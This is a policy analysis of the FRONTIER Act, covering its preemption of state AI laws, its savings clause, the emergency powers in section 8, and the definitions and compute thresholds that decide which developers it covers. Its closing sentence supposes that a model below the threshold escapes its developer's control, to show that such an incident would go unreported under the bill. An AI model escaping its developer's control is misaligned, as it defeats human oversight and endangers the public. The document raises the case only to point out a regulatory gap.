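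This answer works well for disclosure and auditing, because every item under those headings mentions catastrophic risks, but it fails for incident reporting. The incident reporting item covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including stolen model weights and the "material failure of a safety mitigation", neither of which depends on catastrophic risk. Elsewhere it mentions "catastrophic harm", which the bill does not define. Courts also tend to presume that drafters who write "frontier model" in one place and "AI model" in another mean different things. If a state required every AI company to report stolen model weights, the start-up could argue that section 9(b) protects it, even though no federal law would require it to report the theft. The sponsors could fix this by writing "frontier model" and "frontier developer" throughout section 9.

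A smaller gap affects frontier developers. The state laws define their higher tier by revenue, while the federal bill also requires at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A high-revenue company that had trained a frontier model but spent only $800 million on AI in that time could owe an audit in Illinois but not under the bill. If "new" means additional, Illinois could not enforce its audit.

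### The June draft and the November floor

The sponsors had proposed a much broader clause in June, in the discussion draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Section 121 would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models of any size.

| Question | June draft, section 121 | July bill, section 9 |
|---|---|---|
| What states may not do | "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" | "adopt or enforce" |
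| Connecting words | "specifically regulating" | "with respect to" |
| Subject | Development of any AI model | Disclosure, auditing and incident reporting |
| Who is protected | Developers of any AI model | Anyone who builds or owns an AI model, except pure deployers |
| Duration | Three years | No end date |
| Federal replacement | Frameworks, reports and audits for frontier developers; the audit duty ends after three years | Frameworks, reports and audits by tier, with no end date |

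"Development" in the draft covered everything a developer did to a model before release, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether it was safe to deploy. The draft spared laws on what happens after deployment, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that many state laws do not separate development from deployment. A state might bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm, for example, and a company might be able to comply only by retraining the model. Bullock thought the draft might preempt such chatbot laws and would almost certainly preempt California's AB 2013, Colorado's SB 189 and parts of a Texas law, including a ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

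Others read the draft differently. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) said it would not override state laws such as Illinois's SB 315, but the Future of Privacy Forum expected it to affect those laws most. Bullock reported no consensus on which laws it would preempt, and no precedent could settle the question because no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating".

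The July bill is narrower. AB 2013 and the Texas ban, for example, would probably survive because they do not concern catastrophic risk. In *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"* (2026), Trahan's office says that the sponsors reworked the text over seven weeks of comments, and that the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June clause, now supports the bill. But companies gained in two ways. The preemption no longer expires, and "other requirement" may cover duties that courts enforce through damages suits, which "law or regulation" in the June draft probably did not. Section 9(c) may still protect many of those suits. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, still objected to the preemption language.

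On November 19 Trahan released a new summary that changes the clause to floor preemption. According to Broadband Breakfast, state laws more protective than the bill would survive. The full text was to follow, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service, but Broadband Breakfast reported on November 29 that it had not yet appeared. H.R. 9925 as introduced still contains the July wording.

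A floor would close the gap between regulated and shielded companies. A start-up below the threshold has no duties under federal law, so any state duty on it would be more protective and would stand. But for other companies, courts would have to decide which law is more protective. California's law is weaker on incident reporting, since it gives developers 15 days and the July bill gives them 72 hours, but stronger on whistleblowers, whom the bill does not protect. If courts compare provision by provision, California loses only its slower deadline. If they compare whole laws, the result is hard to predict. A floor would also remove most of what companies wanted from preemption, since they would still have to follow the strictest state's law.

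### Section 8(l) and other federal powers

The FRONTIER Act also limits what the federal government may do. Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days in most cases, and a final order lasts up to 90 days, which the Secretary can renew on a new finding. The developer can ask for a hearing and go to court. Section 8(l) makes this procedure the "exclusive means" by which any federal agency or official, including the President, may limit a frontier model on that ground. No other statute authorizes such a limit unless it expressly refers to section 8, and a developer can sue to stop an action that does not follow the procedure.

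The six questions apply here too. Section 8(l) restricts a very broad set of actions, covering anything with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model's development, deployment or internal use. The connecting words are narrower, because the action must rest "in whole or in substantial part" on the ground that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason might therefore escape the limit.

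This matters because the government has already restricted a model by other means. According to Bullock, on June 12, 2026, the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. If the administration acted because the model could soon help cause a catastrophic cyberattack, section 8(l) would have required the Secretary to use section 8 instead. If it acted to keep a sensitive technology from foreign governments, section 8(l) might not have applied.

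Bullock criticized the June order as improvised and lacking due process, and section 8 would address much of that criticism. But section 8(l) makes the response to an emergency depend on one official, the Commerce Secretary. Bullock notes that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. The President could still press a reluctant Secretary to act, or dismiss them.

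Section 8(l) mentions only the federal government. A state court or legislature could try to halt a dangerous model, and neither section 8(l) nor section 9(b) would clearly prevent this. The developer's best argument would be conflict preemption, as in *Geier*, on the ground that Congress gave one official the power to weigh a model's risks and a state order would upset that official's decision. The bill doesn't specify whether the state order or the official's decision should prevail.

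### One national rule or many state laws

President Trump has argued against state AI laws mostly on the grounds that they create a patchwork. In November 2025 he wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes, according to Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. An executive order cannot cancel state laws by itself. The one Trump signed on December 11, 2025 instead told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy, and threatened to withhold some remaining federal broadband funds from states with "onerous" laws, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026). On March 20, 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Jung, who works at the technology policy group TechFreedom, thinks preemption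 still needs a bipartisan compromise in Congress.

The best argument for a single rule is that a developer usually releases the same model everywhere and can't easily train one version for Illinois and another for Ohio. The strictest large state may therefore set the rule for people who never voted for its legislators. If states disagree about how to test a model, the developer pays for several sets of tests that may not make anyone safer.

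Bullock also argues that no state agency can match the Commerce Department's decades of experience in writing complex rules. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, so Bullock expects the same undemanding auditors there as under Anthropic's draft. California's law lets a company comply with a vague document, and Bullock says Elon Musk's company xAI has done so. Bullock adds that national security is a federal job and that the government needs time to build expertise before a crisis.

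The capacity argument supports a strong federal law but does not justify cancelling state laws, because a floor would build the same federal expertise. To justify a ceiling, its supporters need to show that the burden of extra state duties outweighs the protection they add, or that Congress will not pass a federal law without a ceiling. There is some evidence for the second claim. Bullock says that Obernolte had long supported preemption and tried for months to find a Democratic partner, and that Trahan accepted preemption in return for federal oversight. The November change to a floor will test whether the deal can survive without a ceiling.

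The best argument for state laws is that states have acted while Congress has not. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical, and says the June draft copied some of California's almost word for word. State laws also give the public some protection if a federal agency enforces its own rules weakly.

These similarities weaken the patchwork argument as a defense of section 9. The states differ most on chatbots, hiring tools and other everyday uses of AI, which the July bill largely leaves to them. The bill would preempt state laws on catastrophic risk, but only a few states have such laws, and those laws are mostly similar. The remaining differences are small, such as California's 15-day deadline for incident reports, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Supporters of preemption can reply that the laws are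 similar only because they are recent, and that states may diverge as the models become more powerful.

Bullock's main objection to the June draft was that more powerful models may bring risks that persuade states to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026. Preemption would then hold the country to rules that Congress wrote before it understood those risks, and state laws have so far been much easier to pass than federal ones. The June ban would have ended after three years. Section 9, as introduced in July, has no end date, so states could recover their power to pass new laws in the three covered areas only if Congress passed another act.

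## How to read a savings clause

The ban on state laws in section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act begins "Except as provided in subsection (c)", so which laws the states keep depends on that subsection, the act's savings clause. A promise to leave certain laws alone can win votes. In June 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to support a ban on state AI laws once its savings clause named the kinds of law she wanted to protect. She withdrew her support the next day, after lawyers pointed out that the clause probably did not protect those laws.

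A savings clause can fail in three ways. Courts may read it narrowly. A proviso, a condition often introduced by "provided that", may cancel most of its protection. Or its key phrase may have no settled meaning, so nobody knows which laws it protects until courts rule.

### Two car crashes

The injured driver in *Geier v. American Honda* lost even though the federal car-safety act had a savings clause that seemed to protect her suit. Alexis Geier hit a tree in 1992 while driving a 1987 Honda Accord. She was wearing her seat belts, but the car had no airbag, and she and her parents sued Honda for negligent design under the common law, the judge-made law behind most injury suits. The opinion, available on FindLaw, quotes both the act's preemption clause and its savings clause. The preemption clause barred states from having any "safety standard" that differed from the federal one. Under the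 savings clause, compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law".

The Supreme Court began with the preemption clause. On its own, the clause might have blocked lawsuits, because a jury's verdict can work like a safety standard. But that reading would have left hardly any common-law suits for the savings clause to save, so the Court read "safety standard" to mean only statutes and regulations. Up to this point, the savings clause had preserved the lawsuits.

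The Court then held that the clause did not protect suits that conflict with a federal standard. It read "compliance" and "does not exempt" to mean only that a carmaker could not argue that meeting the federal standard automatically excused it. A plaintiff could still demand more safety than a federal minimum. The Court noted that it had repeatedly refused to read savings clauses broadly where this would upset a careful federal scheme. It accepted that Congress could save even conflicting suits, but found no sign that Congress had done so here.

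The Court then had to decide whether Geier's suit conflicted with federal law. The Transportation Department had required passive restraints, such as airbags and automatic belts, in only 10% of each company's 1987 cars, rising in stages to all new cars after September 1989. It wanted a mix of devices, partly because airbags would add about $320 to the price of a car and partly because it feared a public backlash like the one in 1974, when Congress stopped it from requiring a device that kept a car from starting until its occupants buckled up. A duty to put airbags in every car would have undercut both the mix and the schedule, so five of the nine justices held that federal law preempted the suit.

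Justice Stevens, dissenting, objected that neither Congress nor the department had adopted a rule against such suits, and that the majority relied on history and regulatory commentary instead of the text. That reliance is troubling for anyone reading a savings clause, because Geier could not have learned from the act's wording that her claim was lost.

Eleven years later, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result under the same clause in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a head-on collision while wearing only a lap belt in a rear aisle seat of her family's minivan. Two relatives with lap-and-shoulder belts survived. A later version of the same federal standard let carmakers choose either belt for that seat. The California courts had dismissed the family's suit because they read *Geier* to protect any choice the standard left to carmakers.

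The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by eight votes to none, according to SCOTUSblog. As in Geier, the savings clause removed the suit from the preemption clause but did not protect suits that conflicted with the federal standard. This time the Court found no conflict. The department had allowed lap belts mainly because it thought the better belts were not worth their cost in those seats, and it was not seeking a mix of devices. The Court pointed out that many federal safety rules rest on some judgment about cost. If each of them barred stricter state law, every federal minimum would become a maximum, and the savings clause would have little effect. The government's position also mattered, because its lawyers had told the Court that Geier's suit conflicted with the standard but the Williamsons' did not.

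Whether a savings clause protects a lawsuit may therefore depend on reasons an agency gives long after Congress wrote the clause. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would write the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. If the department explained that it wanted companies to try different safeguards, a developer could cite *Geier* against a plaintiff who said the developer should have used a particular one. If the department had only decided that a safeguard cost too much to require, *Williamson* would help the plaintiff.

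### "Generally applicable"

Most proposals to preempt state AI laws make an exception for "generally applicable" laws, so fraud law, for example, would still apply to a company that commits fraud with AI. In *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, Bullock (2025) found very little agreement among experts about what the phrase means in this context, and no court decisions that clarify it much. Bullock is certain only that a generally applicable law does not single out AI. California's SB 53 does not qualify because it puts new requirements specifically on AI companies.

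Cases are harder when a law does not mention AI but lawmakers clearly passed it because of AI. Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act forbids copying an artist's voice without permission by any technological means, but lawmakers were responding to AI voice cloning. Bullock also asks about older laws that were never meant for AI but burden it more than other technologies. A court could therefore look at a law's words, its purpose or its burden on AI, and the three tests can give different answers.

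| Law | Names AI? | Passed because of AI? | Burdens mainly AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer-fraud statute | No | No | No |
| Hiring law against biased tests, interviews or algorithms | Yes | Partly | No |
| California's AB 2013 on training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | No | Yes | Probably |

The consumer-fraud statute is generally applicable under any test, but its use against AI companies may be less protected. In *Morales*, the states lost even though their airline guidelines rested on general fraud statutes. If attorneys general wrote similar guidelines for AI companies, a savings clause might protect the statutes but not the guidelines.

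The hiring law, an invented example, names algorithms but gives every employer the same duty whatever method it uses. A court concerned with unequal treatment would probably save it, but a court that looked only for words about AI might not. If the state also required a yearly bias audit of algorithms but not of written tests, a court would almost certainly not save that requirement, because it singles out the technology.

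AB 2013, which makes developers of generative AI publish information about their training data, is not generally applicable by any test. A state could try to avoid this by requiring anyone who copies more than a million works to list them publicly. That law would not mention AI, but nearly everyone it burdened would be an AI developer, which would put it in the same position as the ELVIS Act. Bullock expects extensive litigation over such cases if Congress enacts the phrase, with courts reaching different conclusions.

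### The moratorium of 2025

The most ambitious attempt so far to cancel state AI laws was a ten-year ban in the 2025 budget bill. Its savings clause changed several times in seven weeks, and together the versions show all three kinds of failure.

IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that the text of the ban appeared on Sunday, May 11, 2025, in a memo from the majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, two days before the committee's markup. The committee approved the bill 29 to 24 along party lines, according to the National Law Review, and the House passed it 215 to 214 on May 22. By then, according to IAPP, the ban covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI and had a new exception for laws with criminal penalties. The ban was on page 277 of a bill of more than a thousand pages, in a section that gave the Commerce Department $500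 million for its computer systems.

States could still have passed AI laws, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* points out, but they could not have enforced them. The ban also covered cities. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) gives the example of Portland, Oregon, which restricts private companies' use of facial recognition in places open to the public.

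The savings clause, which the policy database AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces, exempted criminal provisions and any law that met three conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, help its deployment or streamline procedures such as licensing so that more people would adopt it.
- It put no substantive requirement on AI, unless federal law imposed the same requirement or a generally applicable law treated comparable non-AI systems in the same way.
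- It charged no fee or bond, unless the charge was reasonable and AI paid on the same terms as comparable systems.

The word "and" joined these conditions, so a law had to meet all of them. A consumer-fraud statute meets the second but not the first, because its purpose is not to promote AI. On a literal reading, the exception for generally applicable laws therefore saved almost nothing. Supporters could have answered that a fraud statute does not "regulate" AI and so did not need the exception, but a company facing a suit over its chatbot would have argued otherwise. The drafters probably meant the conditions as alternatives, since the later Senate text treated them that way.

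#### The link to broadband money

Senate Republicans were trying to pass the ban through budget reconciliation, which doesn't require the usual sixty votes, but under the Byrd rule any senator can challenge a provision that is not about the budget. To survive, the ban had to be a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending, as Arnold and Bullock (2025) explain in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied it to a $42 billion program that pays for broadband networks, so that states that regulated AI would lose the money. After the Senate parliamentarian raised concerns, he tied it instead to a new $500 million fund, The Star reported in *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025).

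States seemed able to keep their AI laws by turning down their share of the new fund. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, found a sentence elsewhere in the text that let the Commerce Department take back broadband grants from any state out of compliance, including all $42.45 billion that states had already been awarded. A state that accepted a little of the new money and later broke the ban, even unintentionally, could have lost all its broadband grants. They also thought companies could probably sue to enforce the ban, as airlines had in *Morales*. The Center for American Progress read the text more broadly, as a ban on every state whether or not it took the money.

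The Senate version also dropped the exception for criminal laws. Alvarez (2025) points out in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that this version could have blocked a new Utah law extending the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

#### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise

Blackburn opposed the ban partly because of her state's ELVIS Act. On June 29, she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the ban to five years. She told Axios (2025) that it would exempt laws that protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". The new savings clause listed examples of generally applicable laws, including those on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But it covered only laws that could address AI "without undue or disproportionate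 burden" on AI systems, to the extent reasonably needed for the laws' broader purposes.

The condition could have removed protection from the laws on the list. A law against cloning singers' voices puts almost all of its burden on AI companies because they make the cloning tools. The more precisely a state's law targets a harm from AI, the more disproportionate its burden on AI becomes. And because the condition covered any "undue *or* disproportionate" burden, a law could fail even if its burden was fully justified. Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium*, a second commentary published at 9:55 that evening, that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would most likely not be protected.

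Supporters could reply that the condition applied only to the last item on the list, "a body of common law". Arnold and Bullock thought a comma before the condition made it apply to the whole list, though the clause has no comma there as Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, quoted it in a press release. They also argued that common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, so the condition would have had little effect unless it applied to the statutes too. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that generally applicable laws were already exempt and that the compromise named a few of them. That argument is convincing for fraud statutes but much less so for the ELVIS Act.

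Cantwell's release, *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect...*, warned that the clause would make states and parents prove that a law did not overburden a technology company. It also gave an example unrelated to new technology. Arkansas has restricted automated telemarketing calls since 1981, but its law might not count as generally applicable because it treats automated dialing differently from manual dialing. Cantwell was campaigning against the ban, and some of the release's claims about pending lawsuits are speculative, but the Arkansas example follows from the clause's text.

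On Monday Blackburn abandoned the deal. She told Axios that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass federal protections before blocking state ones. The operative text of the amendment she filed with Cantwell was "Strike section 40012." The Senate adopted it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the ban, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025).

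The near-unanimous Senate vote to strike the ban exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz himself must have voted to strike it, since Tillis was the only senator who did not. Alvarez attributes the ban's defeat to its vague wording and to the way Cruz's staff had twisted the text to fit the budget rules. Supporters soon tried again through the defense bill.

#### Who wrote it

Cruz suggested the idea at a hearing in May, and some technology executives welcomed it, according to WPLN, a Nashville public radio station. Alvarez reports that large AI companies and their trade associations had asked the White House for federal preemption and then lobbied to put the ban in the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* also says that big technology companies pushed for it. The House wording first appeared in the majority staff's memo, and Blackburn and Cruz negotiated the compromise.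 None of these accounts names the person who wrote either text, so there is good evidence that industry wanted the policy but not that a company drafted it.

The misplaced "and" in the House text and the burden condition in the Senate text helped AI companies, but staff working quickly under unusual budget rules could have written both without outside help.

### Section 9(c) of the FRONTIER Act

The savings clause in the FRONTIER Act is better than any version of the moratorium's, mainly because fewer state laws need its protection. Section 9(b) cancels only state rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, so the hypothetical hiring law would survive without an exception. The savings clause, Section 9(c), has four items and matters for laws that do touch those three subjects.

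Item (1) lets states apply "generally applicable laws, regulations, orders, or other requirements" that "do not target artificial intelligence developers". Courts try to give every word some effect, so they may treat "do not target" as a second condition rather than an explanation of the first. They would then face Bullock's question again of whether a law targets developers when it names them, when lawmakers had them in mind, or when they bear most of the burden. The sponsors could settle this by writing "do not expressly single out".

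If a developer publishes a safety framework and ignores it, and a state sues for deception, item (1) should protect the suit because a fraud statute covers every business. It might not protect every remedy. If the state also sought an order requiring the company to hire an auditor, the company could argue that item (1) doesn't protect the order because the order targets a developer. Item (1) also doesn't mention the common law. "Other requirements" probably includes negligence suits, but adding "including common law" would remove the doubt.

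**Item (2): deployers and users.** States may regulate how people and businesses use AI, including through consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal and privacy laws, "provided that no substantive obligations are imposed on developers" in developing, training, evaluating or releasing a model. The proviso is broad because it lacks the word "new", which limits section 9(b), and is not confined to the three covered subjects. A state law barring chatbots from encouraging self-harm might lose item (2)'s protection if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

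However, losing that protection does not by itself preempt the law. The proviso limits an exception, and section 9(b) still preempts only the laws it covers. The chatbot law requires no disclosure, audit or incident report about catastrophic risk, so it should stand. But a company might cite the proviso as evidence that Congress wanted states to stay out of model development altogether, and then argue conflict preemption. The proviso would also have a much greater effect if an amendment widened section 9(b) to cover development, as in the June draft, even if the savings clause stayed the same.

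**Item (3)** lets states adopt laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harm through AI, including rules on sexual content, self-harm, age checks and parental controls. It has no proviso and no burden test, so it gives states what Blackburn thought she had obtained. But it may cover only laws written specifically for minors, not laws that protect adults and children alike.

Under item (4), states may set rules for the AI systems that "State governments" buy or use. A state could perhaps refuse to buy from any developer that did not publish an outside audit, even though section 9(b) would stop it from requiring the audit by law. The opening words of section 9(c) preserve the powers of cities and counties too, but item (4) mentions only state governments, so a school district that set the same condition would have a weaker argument.

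The words "Nothing in this section" introduce all four items, so the items limit only section 9. They do not prevent conflict preemption based on the emergency powers in section 8. They also do not affect section 5(q), which protects the licensed outside verifiers that very large developers must hire. If a verifier carelessly approves a model that then causes a catastrophe, nobody can sue the verifier under state law. The only suit allowed is a federal one for death or serious physical injury, and the plaintiff must prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack would have no claim against the verifier, although item (1) appears to preserve the negligence law it would have used.

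A clause that begins "Nothing in this Act" would be broader, but it might undo parts of the bill that its sponsors want. Drafters who want to save a particular kind of lawsuit can name it and say that it survives even if it conflicts with a federal standard. The Court in *Geier* accepted that Congress has the power to do this.

### A checklist

1. Read the preemption clause first. Which real state laws would it cancel if there were no savings clause?
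2. Does the savings clause limit the whole act or only "this section"? Look for immunities and exclusive powers elsewhere.
3. Does it save laws and lawsuits that conflict with federal rules, or only those that the preemption clause would cancel?
4. Find every "provided that", "unless", "without" and "and". Then take one law that the sponsors say is safe and check it against each condition.
5. If the clause saves "generally applicable" laws, does the bill define them by their words, their purpose or their burden?
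6. Who has to prove that the exception applies, and who can sue?
7. Repeat the exercise whenever an amendment changes the preemption clause, even if the savings clause stays the same.

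## How to read definitions and thresholds

Definitions determine whom a bill covers, though they usually come at the front and look routine. A drafter can exempt a company without naming it, for instance by setting a threshold just above the company's size, or favor a company by describing the kind of business it already runs. Loose wording can also bring in people the sponsors never meant to regulate.

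A reader can check a bill's definitions in five steps:

1. List the defined terms and find every place where the bill uses them.
2. Follow each chain of definitions to its end. If "large developer" depends on "developer", and "developer" depends on "model", an exclusion in the definition of "model" affects all three.
3. Mark the exclusions ("does not include", "for the primary purpose of") and the tests joined by "and", "both" or "all of the following". Every condition added with "and" makes the group smaller.
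4. Run real companies through the definitions, including one the sponsors want to cover, one just below the line and one with an unusual business.
5. Find out who may change the numbers, and in which direction.

### Section 2 of the FRONTIER Act

The heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act depend on a chain of definitions. A "very large frontier developer" must be a "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained or begun to train a "frontier model". A frontier model must be a "foundation model", which must be an "artificial intelligence model". The bill refers to a 2020 statute for the last term, but that statute defines artificial intelligence, not an artificial intelligence model. A court could easily fill that gap.

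The definition of "foundation model" is a bigger obstacle. A model qualifies only if it is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A developer could use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model only on DNA sequences and argue that it meets none of these conditions. If that argument succeeded, the bill would not apply to the model, even though the bill lists biological weapons among the catastrophic risks.

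#### Counting operations

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In later training, much of it reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards to solve problems and follow instructions. The bill counts the operations used in both stages. A model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations of pretraining and 0.1 × 10^26 of later training has a total of 0.9 × 10^26, so it is not a frontier model. With 0.3 × 10^26 of later training, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the model would be a frontier model. If the bill counted only pretraining, it would cover neither model, and developers could stay under the threshold by moving some training to the later stage.

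The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification", but the bill defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a *frontier model* is deployed. This is circular, because the count is used to decide whether a model is a frontier model. The problem would rarely matter, since the bill names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately, but a developer that resumed pretraining on new data could try to argue that the new training doesn't count. "Other additional training" would be safer wording.

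The definition doesn't mention computing spent on a different model. Suppose a developer trains a "teacher" model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keeps it in-house, and uses its answers to train a "student" with 0.4 × 10^26. The teacher is a frontier model, but the developer has to publish a report only when it deploys such a model. Customers use the student, which is below the threshold. The developer wouldn't have to publish a report on either model, though a large developer's risk framework would still have to cover internal use of the teacher.

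It is also unclear whether a company that builds on another's model becomes a frontier developer. A ten-person firm might spend a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a downloaded model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train. The result is a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. But the firm is a frontier developer only if it "trained" that model using the required computing power, and somebody else supplied nearly all of it. The sponsors could exempt such firms by counting only the operations a company performs or pays for, but then two companies could split a training run so that each stays under the threshold.

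Timing causes a smaller problem. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer to include a company that "intends to use" enough computing power, according to an analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The federal bill refers only to having "initiated the training" of a frontier model and does not specify how to treat a run whose final size is undecided.

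#### Tiers and affiliates

Revenue and spending determine a frontier developer's tier. The two conditions for each higher tier are joined by "both", which produces some odd results. All four companies in this table are invented, and each has trained a frontier model:

| Company | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with many customers | $5.1 billion | $10.5 billion | Very large |
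| Lab funded mainly by investors | $4.9 billion | $30 billion | Large |
| Lab with no product | None | $30 billion | Lowest |
| Retail chain with one model | $600 billion | $0.8 billion | Lowest |

The second lab spends almost three times as much on AI as the first but does not have to hire a licensed verifier. If its revenue is growing quickly, it will soon have to, because the 36-month totals are recalculated every month. A lab that earned $3.4 billion of its $4.9 billion in the latest year would cross the threshold within about a month.

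The lab with no product could stay in the lowest tier for years. It would not need a risk framework or an audit, and it would not have to report publicly on a model it used only internally. Safe Superintelligence, which has raised billions of dollars, is roughly this kind of company. When it was founded in 2024, it said its first product would be safe superintelligence.

The spending test alone would keep the retail chain out of the higher tiers, because its AI program is small despite its huge income. The revenue test matters only for companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI without earning much. Companies that can spend $10 billion can afford a verifier, and removing the revenue test from the top tier would bring them into it without affecting any small business.

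To place a company in one of the bill's tiers, a reader needs figures that match the bill's terms. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. The bill counts spending on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI but does not mention the cost of answering customers' requests, which the Epoch figure may include. Even if only a third of that figure counted, Anthropic would be spending about $13 billion a year at that rate. Its revenue is also well above $5 billion, so it would be in the top tier if it had trained a frontier model.

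The totals include affiliates, but the definition of "affiliate" seems to contain a mistake. It covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or is controlled by or under common control with another in that way. Statutes usually say "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the bill would count the revenue of a parent that owned a lab through a holding company but not of a parent that owned the lab directly. A company near a threshold would have good reason to argue for the literal reading, though a judge might reject it.

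The bill's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a third party a model for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. This exclusion usefully lets outside testers examine a model before its release, but it might also cover a months-long "preview" for hundreds of paying customers if the developer said its main purpose was to get feedback.

### Who may change the numbers

Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, "increase" the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision with reasons. A change takes effect at least 180 days after publication and applies only to later obligations.

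The criteria in section 3(f) don't fit a power that can only raise the thresholds. The thresholds should cover only the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk", and the Under Secretary must consider advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware lets more companies reach 10^26 operations, which might justify a higher threshold if their models turned out to be harmless. But better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. If those models are dangerous, meeting the stated aim would require a lower threshold, which the Under Secretary cannot set.

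The official must also consider the expected effect on "the entities subject to sections 5 and 6", mainly the largest developers. No similar phrase directs the official to consider the public, although the focus on catastrophic risk does so indirectly.

There are respectable reasons for a raise-only rule. The bill's penalties reach $1 million per violation per day for breaking its reporting, audit and verification rules and $10 million for violating an emergency order, and some members of Congress would not want an official to extend them to new companies without a vote. Start-ups and their investors can also plan more easily if they know the threshold will never fall. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". But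 Congress could meet the same concern by letting the official lower a threshold only after a long notice period, or by giving itself time to object.

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The department can recommend broader or narrower definitions. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the review mainly as protection against "scope creep", in which ordinary models meet a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the recommendations should limit "frontier model" to models at the frontier of AI development, and should align with any definition adopted in federal law if that is consistent with the act's purposes. A federal definition could therefore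 influence California's law even without preempting it.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The European Commission can change that number and can also designate models below it. This approach is closer to what section 3(f)'s own criteria would require.

### The debate over compute thresholds

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes a further remark that in many cases the models "used considerably less", and reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement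 learning. The FRONTIER Act also includes reinforcement learning in its count.

So if the bill had been in force this year, most new Claude models would not have been frontier models. Anthropic might still be a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out in reply that Kaplan's statement is consistent with the company's largest models being above it. But the company's smaller models would still not be covered, because the public reports, the incident reports and the emergency orders in section 8 all concern frontier models. If a Claude model trained with 0.7 × 10^26 operations escaped Anthropic's control, the company would not have to tell the Commerce Department under this bill.

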